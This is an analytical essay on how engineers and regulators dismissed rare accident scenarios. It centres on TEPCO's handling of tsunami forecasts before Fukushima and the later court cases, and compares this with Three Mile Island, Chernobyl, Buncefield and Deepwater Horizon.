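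These were fair reasons to doubt the forecast, but doubt should lower the probability given to an earthquake, and the civil engineers' method in effect set it to zero. In a 2004 survey by the same engineers' committee, seismologists on average gave a weight of 0.6 to the view that such an earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that it could not strike off Fukushima. Even someone much more sceptical, who gave the forecast a one in ten chance of being right about Fukushima, would have expected one such earthquake there about every 5,300 years. That is nearly twice the frequency of once in 10,000 years that Western European regulators later adopted as the limit for natural hazards. Floods among the reactor buildings would have been less frequent than the earthquakes, because not every such earthquake would send water that high.

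### The meeting of June 2008

TEPCO had to return to the question after September 2006, when Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guidelines and NISA told the power companies to check their existing plants. The guidelines required plants to be safe against any tsunami that could reasonably be assumed to occur, even a very rare one. TEPCO's civil engineers thought they could not ignore the 2002 forecast, because seismologists who had worked on it would also review the company's report. The engineers commissioned a calculation from a subsidiary. The forecast did not describe how the seabed would move, so the subsidiary based its calculation on the 1896 earthquake, which was relatively well recorded, and placed it farther south.

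The calculated flood differed from the one in 2011. The height of 15.7 metres applied only to the southern edge of the site. In front of reactors 1 to 4, the highest calculated wave was 9.3 metres, just below the platform. In the calculation, water came round from the south-east and stood 2 to 2.6 metres deep beside reactor 4. In 2011 the sea came over the whole front and stood up to 5.5 metres deep.

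According to the judgment published by Courts of Japan, the engineers spent more than an hour and a half on 10 June 2008 explaining the calculation to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. To keep the site dry with a wall alone, TEPCO would need to build one ten metres high on top of the ten-metre platform. With a breakwater offshore, a wall of about three metres might be enough. The engineers also showed Muto a curve from a method still under development, which put the frequency of water reaching the higher platform between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year.

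Muto asked how far he could trust the calculation. An engineer replied that the forecast gave no clear grounds and that there was no seismological reason to use the 1896 earthquake as the model, but that it could not be ruled out scientifically and the reviewers would insist on it. Muto asked for more work on the permits for a breakwater and on protecting equipment. By early August he had decided instead that TEPCO would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast, and would then build whatever defences the society found necessary.

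TEPCO could reasonably want a second opinion on a disputed forecast, though it was asking a body whose committee, in 2002, had placed no earthquake source in the trench off Fukushima. TEPCO's main fault was doing nothing about the larger wave while it waited. The IAEA lists the company's reasons: there was no record of a great earthquake off Fukushima, every other power company used the civil engineers' method, and the government's disaster council had left the forecast earthquake out of its own planning. These are arguments against accepting 15.7 metres as a permanent design basis, but they do not explain why TEPCO could not have put watertight doors on the emergency generator rooms in the meantime.

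Cost does not explain the delay well either. Government investigators later reported that TEPCO's engineers expected the sea defences to take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. The Tokyo District Court eventually put the damage from the accident at 13.3 trillion yen. If the defences had cost 50 billion yen, a chance of about 1 in 270 of preventing such damage would have justified building them, even counting only money. But defences begun in the summer of 2008 would not have been ready by March 2011, so only quicker measures or a shutdown could have helped in time.

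In practice, TEPCO's managers treated the wave as unproven and planned as if it did not exist. This differed slightly from the usual reasons for leaving out a danger. They had heard of the wave and had not shown it to be impossible, and their estimate that it was very improbable came from a method that nobody yet considered fit for use. German law, at least since the Wyhl decision, would have obliged the authorities to weigh such a suspicion before anyone had proved it, but NISA did not yet know about the calculation.

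### The Jogan tsunami and the last warnings

In 869, the Jogan tsunami carried sand far inland over the Sendai plain, north of Fukushima. Geologists later spent decades tracing the deposits, and in 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake and colleagues proposed an earthquake of about magnitude 8.4 off Miyagi and Fukushima as the source. TEPCO used their model to calculate waves of 8.7 to 9.2 metres, and the IAEA records "no inundation" for the plant's ground at 10 and 13 metres.

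Even the lowest of the trial waves would have put the pump ledge about five metres under water. TEPCO had raised the motors there only enough for a wave of about six metres. The seawater pumps carried away the reactors' heat and also cooled most of the emergency generators, so losing them would probably have left the plant dependent on the outside power grid.

In June 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked a government panel reviewing TEPCO's earthquake report why the report left out the Jogan earthquake. The officials deferred tsunamis to a later stage of the review, which NISA expected to finish by 2016. Meanwhile, TEPCO drilled five holes along the coast to look for sand left by tsunamis. It found deposits in the two northern holes but none in the three southern ones, concluded that this did not fit Satake's model well, and proposed further drilling. The evidence was mixed, but the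 sand showed that a large tsunami had reached part of this coast, which the written records from Fukushima had not shown.

The operator of the Tokai nuclear plant, further south, acted on less evidence than Fukushima's operator had. In 2007 the prefecture of Ibaraki published its own tsunami scenario for disaster planning, and the Tokai operator then raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 7 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there, though this height was measured from a different datum than the wall's.

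TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami defences in August 2010. TEPCO reported the calculation of 15.7 metres to NISA on 7 March 2011, nearly three years after receiving it and four days before the earthquake.

### How the flood took away power and cooling together

Three of the plant's six reactors were running at 2.46 pm on 11 March 2011, when a fault about 450 kilometres long ruptured off the coast, causing a magnitude 9.0 earthquake. Control rods stopped the chain reactions. The shaking cut all the power lines to the plant, and the emergency diesel generators started. The tsunami arrived about 45 minutes later. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, describes what happened when it struck.

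The water wrecked the seawater pumps on the low ledge. The reactors could no longer pass their heat to the ocean, and most of the generators lost their cooling water too. Some generators were air-cooled, like the one that saved reactors 5 and 6, but those at reactors 1 to 4 depended on switchboards in a basement that flooded, so even a working generator could not have delivered its power. The batteries for reactors 1 and 2 also flooded, and the operators lost their instruments and most of their lights.

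Fukushima had several generators so that if one failed, another could replace it. Like the two shutdown systems at Kalkar, they were a safeguard only to the extent that they were independent. A single flood disabled generators, pumps and switchboards together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Reactor 1 melted first because it had lost its cooling at once. Its fuel began to be damaged three or four hours after the earthquake, before the operators could know that their emergency cooling had failed. Hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which leaked into the building and exploded on the afternoon of 12 March. Debris from the explosion cut a cable and a hose that workers had just laid to reactor 2.

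Reactor 3 lasted longer because its batteries, which stood on an intermediate floor, stayed dry and kept the emergency cooling running until about 35 hours after the earthquake. Fuel damage began some eight hours later, and the reactor building exploded on 14 March. Hydrogen from reactor 3 probably travelled through a shared vent into the building of reactor 4, which also exploded, although that reactor contained no fuel at the time. Reactor 2 lost its cooling about 70 hours after the earthquake and suffered fuel damage at about 77 hours.

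Japan's government estimated in June 2011 that the plant had released about 15 per cent as much radioactivity into the air as Chernobyl. More than 22,600 people were still living away from their homes in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

### Onagawa: a lower design basis and a higher site

The same earthquake struck the Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres to the north. The tsunami there reached 13.8 metres by the IAEA's figures, slightly higher than at the Fukushima shore, but its three reactors all shut down safely.

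Onagawa's design basis was at first less strict than Fukushima's. The plant's owner, Tohoku Electric, relied on historical literature, much as TEPCO had done, and in 1970 estimated a tsunami height of only 2 to 3 metres. It nevertheless built the plant on ground at 14.8 metres. Later estimates rose to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002, both still below the level of the site. Accounts of the decision credit Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company who knew of the Jogan tsunami and insisted on high ground.

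Onagawa's engineers had better reasons to be cautious than TEPCO's. Their plant stands on a coast of narrow inlets that make a tsunami higher, in a region with a long record of disastrous tsunamis. TEPCO was building on a straight coast with almost no such record. The comparison shows that a site at 14.8 metres was affordable in 1970, but it does not prove that any competent company would have built at that height in Fukushima.

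Onagawa was also lucky. The water stopped about a metre short of the original ground level, and the ground had sunk in the earthquake, so the real margin may have been smaller. One outside power line also survived. If the wave had been somewhat larger, Onagawa might have needed the protection inside its buildings that Fukushima lacked.

### Could TEPCO have prevented the accident?

Acton and Hibbs argue that TEPCO and NISA paid too little attention to evidence of great tsunamis about once every thousand years, modelled the waves badly, and did not follow up the 2008 calculation. They also name measures that could have saved the plant even after it flooded, such as moving generators and batteries uphill or into watertight bunkers, and protecting the seawater pumps or building another way to remove heat. European operators had strengthened their plants after a flood at Blayais in France in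 1999, and Japanese companies knew about it.

The Japanese parliament's investigation commission called the accident "profoundly manmade" in 2012. It blamed both TEPCO and the regulators, because the officials who should have forced the company to act had come to defend its interests. The tsunami researchers Costas Synolakis and Utku Kânoğlu also judged the accident manmade in 2015, and criticised TEPCO's tsunami modelling as work that hardly any experienced specialist would have produced.

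TEPCO argues that the 2008 calculation had no reasonable source model. The forecast gave a possible location for an earthquake but not its characteristics, so the subsidiary used a model from another part of the trench. On this view, the 15.7-metre figure came from a "what if" exercise, and no manager could treat it as the height of an expected wave.

The description is accurate, but in the absence of a proper model for the trench off Fukushima, TEPCO's standard method assumed that no earthquake would occur there. That assumption had no better support. TEPCO's engineers had told Muto that accepting the forecast would make it hard to explain why the 1896 earthquake had not been used. The IAEA found that the calculation came close to the 2011 flood. This is true of the highest figure, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the real earthquake was far larger and the water came from more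 directions.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. People remember the 2002 forecast because a tsunami followed. The seismologists had graded their confidence in forecasts of eighteen earthquakes around Japan, and five, including this one, got only a C for location. A country that built ten-metre walls for every such forecast would waste a lot of money. Very few Japanese seismologists expected a magnitude 9 earthquake in this trench, and it would be unfair to blame TEPCO's managers for not expecting it either.

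But most of the criticism does not depend on hindsight. The calculation, the sand deposits, the flood at Blayais and the new wall at Tokai were all known before March 2011. TEPCO's engineers could have made the case for watertight doors without predicting the exact earthquake, because they knew that a few metres of water would disable the emergency power supply and that nobody could rule out such a flood. The critics' case is weak where it claims that these measures would certainly have worked. With the seawater pumps gone, a dry generator would have restored instruments and some pumping, but the crews would still have needed another way to remove the heat. The generator would probably have gained them days, and events at reactor 3 had shown how badly they needed time.

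### Would a wall have stopped it? The state's liability

Residents sued both TEPCO and the state. TEPCO has to compensate them under a statute that makes nuclear plant operators liable without fault, so the residents did not need to show that the company could have foreseen the wave. According to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, TEPCO's liability became final in March 2022. To win against the state, the residents had to show that the responsible minister had wrongly failed to order better protection and that such an order would have prevented the accident.

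On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan ruled for the state by three votes to one. It concluded that much the same accident might well have happened even if the minister had acted. The court accepted the 2008 calculation as reasonable. Before 2011, engineers protected plants from tsunamis by keeping the site dry, so TEPCO would probably have built a wall against the calculated wave. That wall would have been strongest in the south-east, and in 2011 the sea would have come over from the east. The court did not decide whether officials should have foreseen a flood.

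Judge Mamoru Miura, dissenting, argued that a wall would have taken years to build and that leaving the generators exposed until then was unacceptable. Watertight doors and seals were quicker to install, and some plants in Japan and abroad already had them. Judge Hiroyuki Kanno replied that before the accident hardly any expert had proposed waterproofing as the main protection against a tsunami, and that courts must not apply later standards. Miura answered that experts could not have discussed a calculation that TEPCO had not disclosed.

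Miura's argument is stronger. If a court measures a company's duty by what the industry did at the time, a company that withheld information that might have changed industry practice helps to define its own duty. Kanno is right that a judge should not invent a safety measure after the event, but Miura relied on a measure that engineers already used.

Judge Koichi Kusano, who voted with the majority, asked instead what would have happened if the earthquake had been only as large as the one forecast in 2002 and TEPCO had still done nothing. He concluded that the plant might well have survived, because the shaking would have been too weak to cut the outside power lines and less water would have reached the switchboards. His reasoning depended partly on two coincidences: reactor 3 was drawing its outside power through reactor 2 that day, and reactor 4 had no fuel in it. Kusano wrote that he found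 this chilling, and a regulator studying the forecast in advance could not have counted on either coincidence.

The ruling has decided most of the later cases. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court let eight High Court judgments stand, according to *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), a list of residents' suits from MEXT, the ministry that handles nuclear compensation. About 1,900 people were parties to these cases. In one of them, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024), the Tokyo High Court held that officials could not have foreseen a wave above the site level from an earthquake like Jogan. This finding agrees with TEPCO's trial calculation but does not address the pumps on the lower ledge.

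The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a group of 176 people who had fled to Hokkaido withdrew their claims against the state and settled with TEPCO, which apologised to them. On 2 September the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of 221 plaintiffs, who had asked for 2.9 billion. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, a Xinhua report by 张 (2026), says the court cleared the state because, it found, supervision would hardly have prevented the accident. On 28 October the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 people a little over 63 million yen, about 300,000 yen each, and it too dismissed the claim against the state.

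### How likely must a wave be before managers have to act?

The courts did have to rule on foreseeability in the cases against TEPCO's managers. Prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel twice voted to have three managers tried for professional negligence. The charges concerned 44 hospital patients who died after the evacuation and 13 people injured in the explosions. One defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in October 2024. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takeguro, Muto's former superior in the nuclear division.

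In the Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), the judges asked whether the managers had recognised a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above ten metres. They found that the 2002 forecast could not have led the managers to recognise this, since it lacked positive evidence, the body that issued it had graded it low, and other authorities had not fully adopted it. The lawyers acting as prosecutors could not show that TEPCO would have finished a wall in time, so they argued that it should have shut the plant down. This made their task harder, because the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that stopping a large power station is a drastic step and requires correspondingly strong grounds.

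The legal scholar 前田 (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, considered this the expected result under Japan's existing negligence law. A high threshold is reasonable for a criminal conviction but would be a poor guide to safety. The Kalkar ruling allows a licence only if serious harm is practically excluded. Many dangers are not practically excluded yet fall short of what the Japanese court meant by a realistic possibility, and the 15.7-metre wave seems to have been one of them. An acquittal therefore does not mean that the managers were right to leave the wave out of their plans.

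In a separate opinion, Kusano wrote that the prosecution had picked the wrong duty, and that TEPCO should have reported the 2008 calculation to the government promptly. The government could then have ordered protection. Every reactor had to stop for inspection at least once every thirteen months, and could not have restarted until it met the order. All the threatened reactors might therefore have been shut down in March 2011, even if no wall had been finished. He admitted that this depends on whether NISA would have acted, and its record gives little reason for confidence. But reporting a disputed forecast to someone with the authority to decide is much less demanding for a manager than closing a plant because of it.

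Shareholders sued separately to make the former managers repay TEPCO's losses. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13.3 trillion yen. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges found that the forecast had "considerable scientific reliability" and held that a nuclear operator must prevent a severe accident even if the possibility is remote.

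The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025. It accepted that operators have a duty to prevent a severe accident, but weighed the enormous damage against the importance of the electricity supply, using the knowledge and social standards of the time. The managers had a duty to take precautions only if they could foresee the tsunami clearly enough, and the court found that they could not. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the judges did not regard the long-term forecast as "pressing data" that called for immediate measures. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

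The two courts saw largely the same documents but disagreed about how much evidence of a grave danger is needed before a company must act. The District Court considered the scale of a nuclear accident a reason to act on a forecast by respected seismologists, even though others disputed it. The High Court concluded that the managers could wait because the forecast was disputed. But the managers controlled part of the evidence, since they decided how quickly to have the forecast examined and whom to tell about the calculation. If a company has to act only once the evidence is strong, it can postpone that duty by investigating slowly.

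## Did other disasters begin as scenarios that had been ruled out?

TEPCO's managers never formally ruled out a large tsunami at Fukushima, because they were still waiting for advice about it. Before each of four other disasters, a written rule, safety report or plan had left the accident out. Official investigators later examined all four, so readers can compare the reasons for leaving each accident out with what happened.

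### Three Mile Island and the ninth class

American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of large projects, including nuclear plants, before approving them. In December 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the nuclear industry, proposed sorting accidents into nine classes for these studies. Applicants could skip Class 1, because its accidents were trivial, and Class 9, which covered successive failures more severe than the design basis assumed.

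A policy statement that Denton sent for publication after the accident records the argument for skipping Class 9 (Denton, 1980, *Request for Transmittal of Statement of Interim Policy to Office of Federal*). The commission admitted that the consequences could be severe, but thought the probability so small that the environmental risk was "extremely low". It pointed to the multiple barriers around the fuel, careful manufacture, regular testing and conservative design. Marburger's formula, R = p × D, defines risk as probability times damage, but the commission declared the risk small without calculating either. Critics soon objected that nobody had supplied a supporting analysis.

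The proposal never became a final rule, but officials followed it for more than eight years. The accident assessment was typically a two-page summary, according to *Item A-33*, a later account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over in 1975. That same year, the first detailed study of reactor risk found that most of the danger came from Class 9 accidents, which applicants were not discussing.

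The NRC's staff made a few exceptions. They considered a core melt at a proposed floating plant because molten fuel could fall into the water, although they thought a melt no more likely there than on land. This was sensible, but it undermined the general argument that a melt was too improbable to matter whatever its consequences. If the consequences could matter despite the low probability, somebody should have examined them for plants on land too.

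On 26 December 1978 a federal appeals court, ruling on a plant in Florida, confirmed that the NRC need not consider Class 9 accidents. The reason was that such accidents were extremely improbable, according to the law reporter ELR's summary of the judgment, *Hodder v. NRC* (1978).

Three months later, on 28 March 1979, a minor fault shut down the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve on the cooling circuit opened and then stuck open. Water escaped through it and the emergency pumps started, as the designers had intended. But the operators saw a high water level in the tank that controls the pressure, concluded that the circuit was too full, and cut back the pumps. Much of the core lost its water, and about half the core melted.

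The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the accident would have been insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not think this explained very much. Engineers had concentrated on the break of a huge pipe and paid much less attention to small leaks, where more depends on the operators. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's systems safety division, described a "mindset" in which the operator was "a force for good". Analysts who left operators out of their calculations thought they were being cautious, because they assumed that operators could only help. In the first few minutes of the accident, more than 100 alarms went off, and no instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam.

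Operators had already made the same mistake at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and they turned off the emergency cooling. The circumstances were milder and the core survived. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in writing that the next occasion might be very serious and urged clear instructions for operators, but none followed. Such valves had stuck open nine times at the manufacturer's plants. The President's Commission found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several warnings of this kind.

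The accident did little physical harm outside the plant, because the containment held most of the radioactivity. The commissioners gave as an example an estimate of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the roughly two million people living within 50 miles, which means about an even chance of no extra deaths. But the neglect of severe accidents had also affected emergency planning. The official zone for protective action extended only two miles from the plant, while NRC officials were discussing evacuation out to twenty. Nearby communities had almost no detailed plans, and local officials did their most useful planning during the accident.

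Afterwards the NRC staff considered moving accidents like this one, which "must now be considered credible", into Class 8 and keeping a smaller Class 9. That would have added the most recent accident to the list without changing the method. In 1980 the commissioners abolished the classes instead. New environmental statements had to discuss core melts, give about equal attention to their probability and consequences, and identify the major uncertainties.

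The commissioners nevertheless added that they expected the new reviews to reach much the same conclusions. Two of them, Gilinsky and Bradford, reasonably objected that nobody could fairly reassess a mistaken position while announcing the result in advance. Describing an accident also does not oblige anyone to build protection against it, and the dispute over protection continued for years. ELR's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* summarises a later appeals ruling that the NRC had not adequately considered design changes to make severe accidents less harmful. The agency's licensing officials had relied on a policy statement that existing designs were safe enough.

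### Chernobyl and the conditions that would never occur

The Soviet designers of the RBMK reactor made a stronger claim than the Americans, having calculated that one kind of runaway would not happen. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) includes a 1991 report in which a commission for the Soviet nuclear regulator compared the design documents for Chernobyl's fourth reactor with the safety rules of the time.

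In an RBMK, as in the breeder at Kalkar, the chain reaction could speed up when the coolant boiled away. The designers knew this, but they calculated that after a large pipe break the reaction would strengthen only briefly and then die out as the water disappeared, even without the control rods. They therefore did not examine how to shut the reactor down after a leak. In calculations from 1980, 1985 and 1987, the reaction did not die out on its own, and the peak effect of losing the water was two and a half times the designers' figure.

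They also disregarded the rupture of many fuel channels at once. The core had more than 1,600 of these pressure tubes under a 2,000-tonne lid, and the space around them could withstand the steam from two broken tubes. If many more broke together, the steam would lift the lid and tear off the remaining tubes.

The control rods also had a defect. Each had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, there was 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod came down and the graphite pushed the water out, the reaction at the bottom of the core strengthened for a few seconds. Physicists observed this in late 1983, when they started up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none. According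 to the IAEA's advisers, there was apparently a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered "would never occur".

The conditions that had been ruled out occurred at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The operators were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level, and they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep it running. Then they started an emergency shutdown. Later research found that a shutdown quickly damped the reaction when the equivalent of about thirty rods was still in the core, but strengthened it for the first eight seconds when the equivalent of only seven was. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group was not certain what started the power surge, but thought the rods had probably been decisive. The reactor exploded, and about thirty workers and firefighters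 died within months.

An earlier warning came in 1975, when an RBMK reactor at Leningrad suffered fuel damage and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but a ministry commission set up afterwards saw that the reactors needed to shut down faster. The Kurchatov Institute, which was scientifically responsible for the design, wanted an additional system to do this. The operators at Chernobyl did not learn the real causes of the Leningrad accident. After 1986, engineers installed a system that inserted its rods in 2.5 seconds instead of 18.

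In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl accident was caused by an extremely improbable combination of rule violations. Improbability had also helped to excuse the reactor's design before the accident. Some of the acts they cited were not violations, since no rule forbade running the reactor at such low power and the chief engineer had authorised the crew to disconnect the emergency cooling. The operators did change the test on the spot, which the advisers still considered reprehensible. But the 1991 commission thought a reactor with these properties was likely to get into an emergency sooner or later.

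The designers accepted the strong effect of boiling partly because of cost, since they wanted more energy from each load of fuel.

### Buncefield and the wrong kind of fire

Buncefield was a large fuel depot north-west of London. British safety officials advise local councils on building near such sites, basing their advice on the worst accident they consider credible. At Buncefield they assumed that the largest petrol tank would burst, petrol would spill over the low wall (bund) around it, and the resulting pool would burn. In 2001 they used this scenario to set 185 metres as the distance within which councils had to consult them.

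In July 2006 the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reported that a huge vapour cloud from the storage tanks had not seemed credible enough to plan for. Officials and operators had considered a vapour cloud where lorries loaded fuel, but judged it less dangerous to the neighbours than a large pool fire.

On the evening of 10 December 2005 petrol began to flow into Tank 912. At about three in the morning the gauge stopped moving, although the tank was still filling. A separate switch should have cut off the supply when the tank was full, but it failed. From about 5.20 petrol poured over the top, broke into droplets as it fell, and evaporated. A cloud of vapour about two metres deep flowed over the bund, a wall built to hold spilled liquid, and spread across neighbouring car parks. It exploded at 6.01. Based on the recorded pumping rates, roughly 400 cubic metres of petrol had escaped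 by then.

*Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*, a summary by the law firm CMS, gives the number of injured as 43. Nobody died, surely in part because the explosion happened early on a Sunday. A standard method predicted a blast pressure of 20 to 50 millibars in the car parks, enough to break windows and damage roofs. Investigators estimated the actual pressure at 700 to 1,000 millibars, which can destroy any unreinforced building. Vapour had also got into the fire pumphouse beside the tanks. The pumphouse was lost, probably in an explosion, which left the site without its firefighting water.

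Experts at first called the Buncefield explosion unprecedented. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* of August 2007 acknowledges that earlier cases then came to light. The board had listed seven since 1962, including explosions at overfilled petrol tanks in Newark in 1983, Naples in 1985, Jacksonville in 1993 and Laem Chabang, Thailand, in 1999. At Newark the vapour ignited 300 metres from the tank.

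The earlier cases showed that an overfilled tank could produce an explosive cloud, but they were weaker evidence for an explosion as violent as Buncefield's. A flame speeds up when it passes through pipework and similar obstacles, which Naples had and Buncefield mostly lacked. Nobody seemed to have investigated the earlier cases thoroughly, either. The board's advisers wrote that no hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated such a severe explosion, and they could not yet explain it themselves. Regulators later found a more ordinary warning inside the depot, where the gauge on tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the end of August.

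Nobody seems to have estimated a probability before calling the scenario "not credible", so the case is closer to a danger that nobody had thought through than to one judged improbable.

### Deepwater Horizon and the spill BP said it could handle

In February 2009 BP sent the American offshore regulator its plan for Macondo, an exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico under about 1,500 metres of water. BP wrote that an oil spill was unlikely and that it expected no significant harm from one, given the distance to shore and its ability to respond. The regulator's rules did not require BP to describe how a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas, might unfold. The regulator approved the plan without a detailed environmental review, having decided long before that such wells did not normally need one. The law governing these reviews was the same one under which nuclear regulators had once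 left out Class 9 accidents.

BP had estimated that, in the worst case, an uncontrolled blowout might release 162,000 barrels a day, and had told the regulator that it could deal with a spill of that size as far as practicable. The government later estimated that the real well released much less, about 62,000 barrels a day at first.

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from Transocean, tested the cement at the bottom of the well. They lowered the pressure above it to see whether fluid would leak in. The pressure in the drill pipe kept rising, which meant that the cement was leaking, but the crew and BP's representatives found another explanation and accepted the test. They began to replace the heavy drilling mud with seawater. Oil and gas rose to the rig and exploded, killing eleven people. The blowout preventer on the seabed, a stack of valves with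 blades meant to cut the pipe and seal the well, also failed, and the well flowed for 87 days.

The presidential commission on the spill described a close precedent in its January 2011 report. In December 2009, a Transocean crew in the North Sea tested a barrier and judged it sound, but it failed while they were replacing mud with seawater. They closed the well in time. Transocean warned its North Sea crews, but the warning did not reach the Deepwater Horizon. A 2004 study for the regulator had also found that only three of fourteen new rigs had equipment with blades able to cut the pipe at the rig's greatest working depth.

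BP said it left a disastrous spill out of its plan because one was unlikely, and it was confident in its ability to respond. The influence of cost is less evident in the plan than in the drilling, where the commission found that many of the decisions that made the blowout more likely also saved time and money.

### What kind of mistake was it?

| Accident | Where the scenario was left out | Reason given or implied | Earlier warning | Main mistake |
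|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1971 proposal for environmental reviews | Too improbable | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Wrong probability |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Design safety documents of the 1970s | Impossible, or would never occur | Leningrad, 1975; rod tests, 1983 | False assumption about a safeguard |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Planning advice to councils | Not credible | Overfilled tanks from 1983 | Missing scenario |
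| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | BP's 2009 exploration plan | Unlikely and manageable | North Sea, 2009 | False assumption about safeguards |

The last column is a simplification. At Three Mile Island, the estimated probability was wrong largely because analysts had misjudged the operators. But a single accident is poor evidence about a probability. The nine stuck valves are better evidence, because they show that the accident could begin with a fairly common fault. After that, much depended on how tired operators read one gauge at night.

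The type of mistake affects what might have prevented it. More attention to valve failures could have corrected the American estimate. At Buncefield, officials could have refined their calculations of burning petrol pools for years without learning anything about vapour clouds. For Chernobyl, somebody had to lower the rods from their highest position and watch what happened. Physicists did this more than two years before the accident, but nobody had both the authority and the will to act on the result.

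### The scenarios that never happened

These four cases are a biased sample. People study them because the accidents happened, but no commission of inquiry examines the thousands of scenarios that engineers dismissed and that never occurred.

Suppose that engineers across many industries have dismissed 10,000 scenarios, and that each really does have a one in 100,000 chance of occurring per year. Over forty years they should expect 10,000 × 40 × 10⁻⁵ = 4 of them to occur, even if every estimate was accurate. If they had dismissed only 100 such scenarios, the expected number would be 0.04, and four disasters would be strong evidence that they had underestimated the risks. Nobody knows which number of dismissed scenarios is closer to the truth, so the number of famous disasters is very weak evidence of how well engineers judge what to dismiss.

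Warnings raise the same difficulty. An inquiry with hundreds of witnesses will usually find a memo that raised concerns, but there may be just as many such memos about accidents that never happened. Suppose somebody had warned of three of the four disasters in the example. If 7,500 of the 10,000 scenarios had warnings on file, a warning would have no predictive value, because scenarios with warnings would have occurred at the same rate as those without (3 in 7,500 and 1 in 2,500). If only 1,000 had warnings, a scenario with a warning would have been 27 times as likely to occur as one without (3 in 1,000 against 1 in 9,000).

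To find out, researchers would have to start from the safety documents rather than the disasters. They might go through every safety report that operators of reactors, fuel depots and oil wells filed in a given year, and list the accidents each one left out, with the reason and any warnings. Whoever made the list should not know what happened later. The researchers would then follow each scenario for decades, counting accidents, near misses and years of operation.

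Researchers would also have to decide beforehand how broadly to define a scenario. Three Mile Island, for example, counts as "a core melt" but not as "a core melt after the largest pipe breaks". The list would omit any scenario nobody had thought of. To catch those, they would need a second sample that included all accidents, even minor ones, and would have to check which of them the safety reports had covered. The Buncefield board's list of seven is a small start, but it leaves out the petrol tanks that overflowed without exploding.

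Without such a sample, the four cases cannot show how often people are wrong to dismiss a danger. They can refute a claim that something is impossible, since one counterexample is enough. Some of the arguments for dismissing a danger were also bad regardless of what happened next. For example, the Atomic Energy Commission had no analysis to support its 1971 claim about Class 9 accidents, and the claim would have been just as unsupported if the valve at Three Mile Island had closed.

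In all four cases, somebody had specific evidence against a trusted safeguard before the accident: a memo about operators, a test of the rods, a gauge that kept sticking, a study of the blades. Checking that evidence did not require estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The existence of this evidence is more informative than the fact that trusted safeguards failed in all four cases. Much of that pattern comes from selection, because a well-protected plant rarely has a disaster unless its safeguards fail.

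## How far can a very small probability be trusted?

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission claimed that the worst reactor accidents were too improbable to discuss, but it had only a guess to support this, not a calculation. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission had polled experts in 1957 about a sudden loss of cooling water in which the emergency cooling and the containment also failed. It put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

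In 1972 the commission set out to replace such guesses with a calculation. About sixty people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of an accident that would quickly kill a thousand or more people at one in 100 million.

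### From failed pumps to melted cores

American plants of the kind Rasmussen's team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. Even if a core melted every 67 reactor-years on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of getting through 200 without a melt. The team could therefore use this record to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 1 in 67 per reactor-year. It had to reach its much lower estimate, 1 in 20,000, by calculation.

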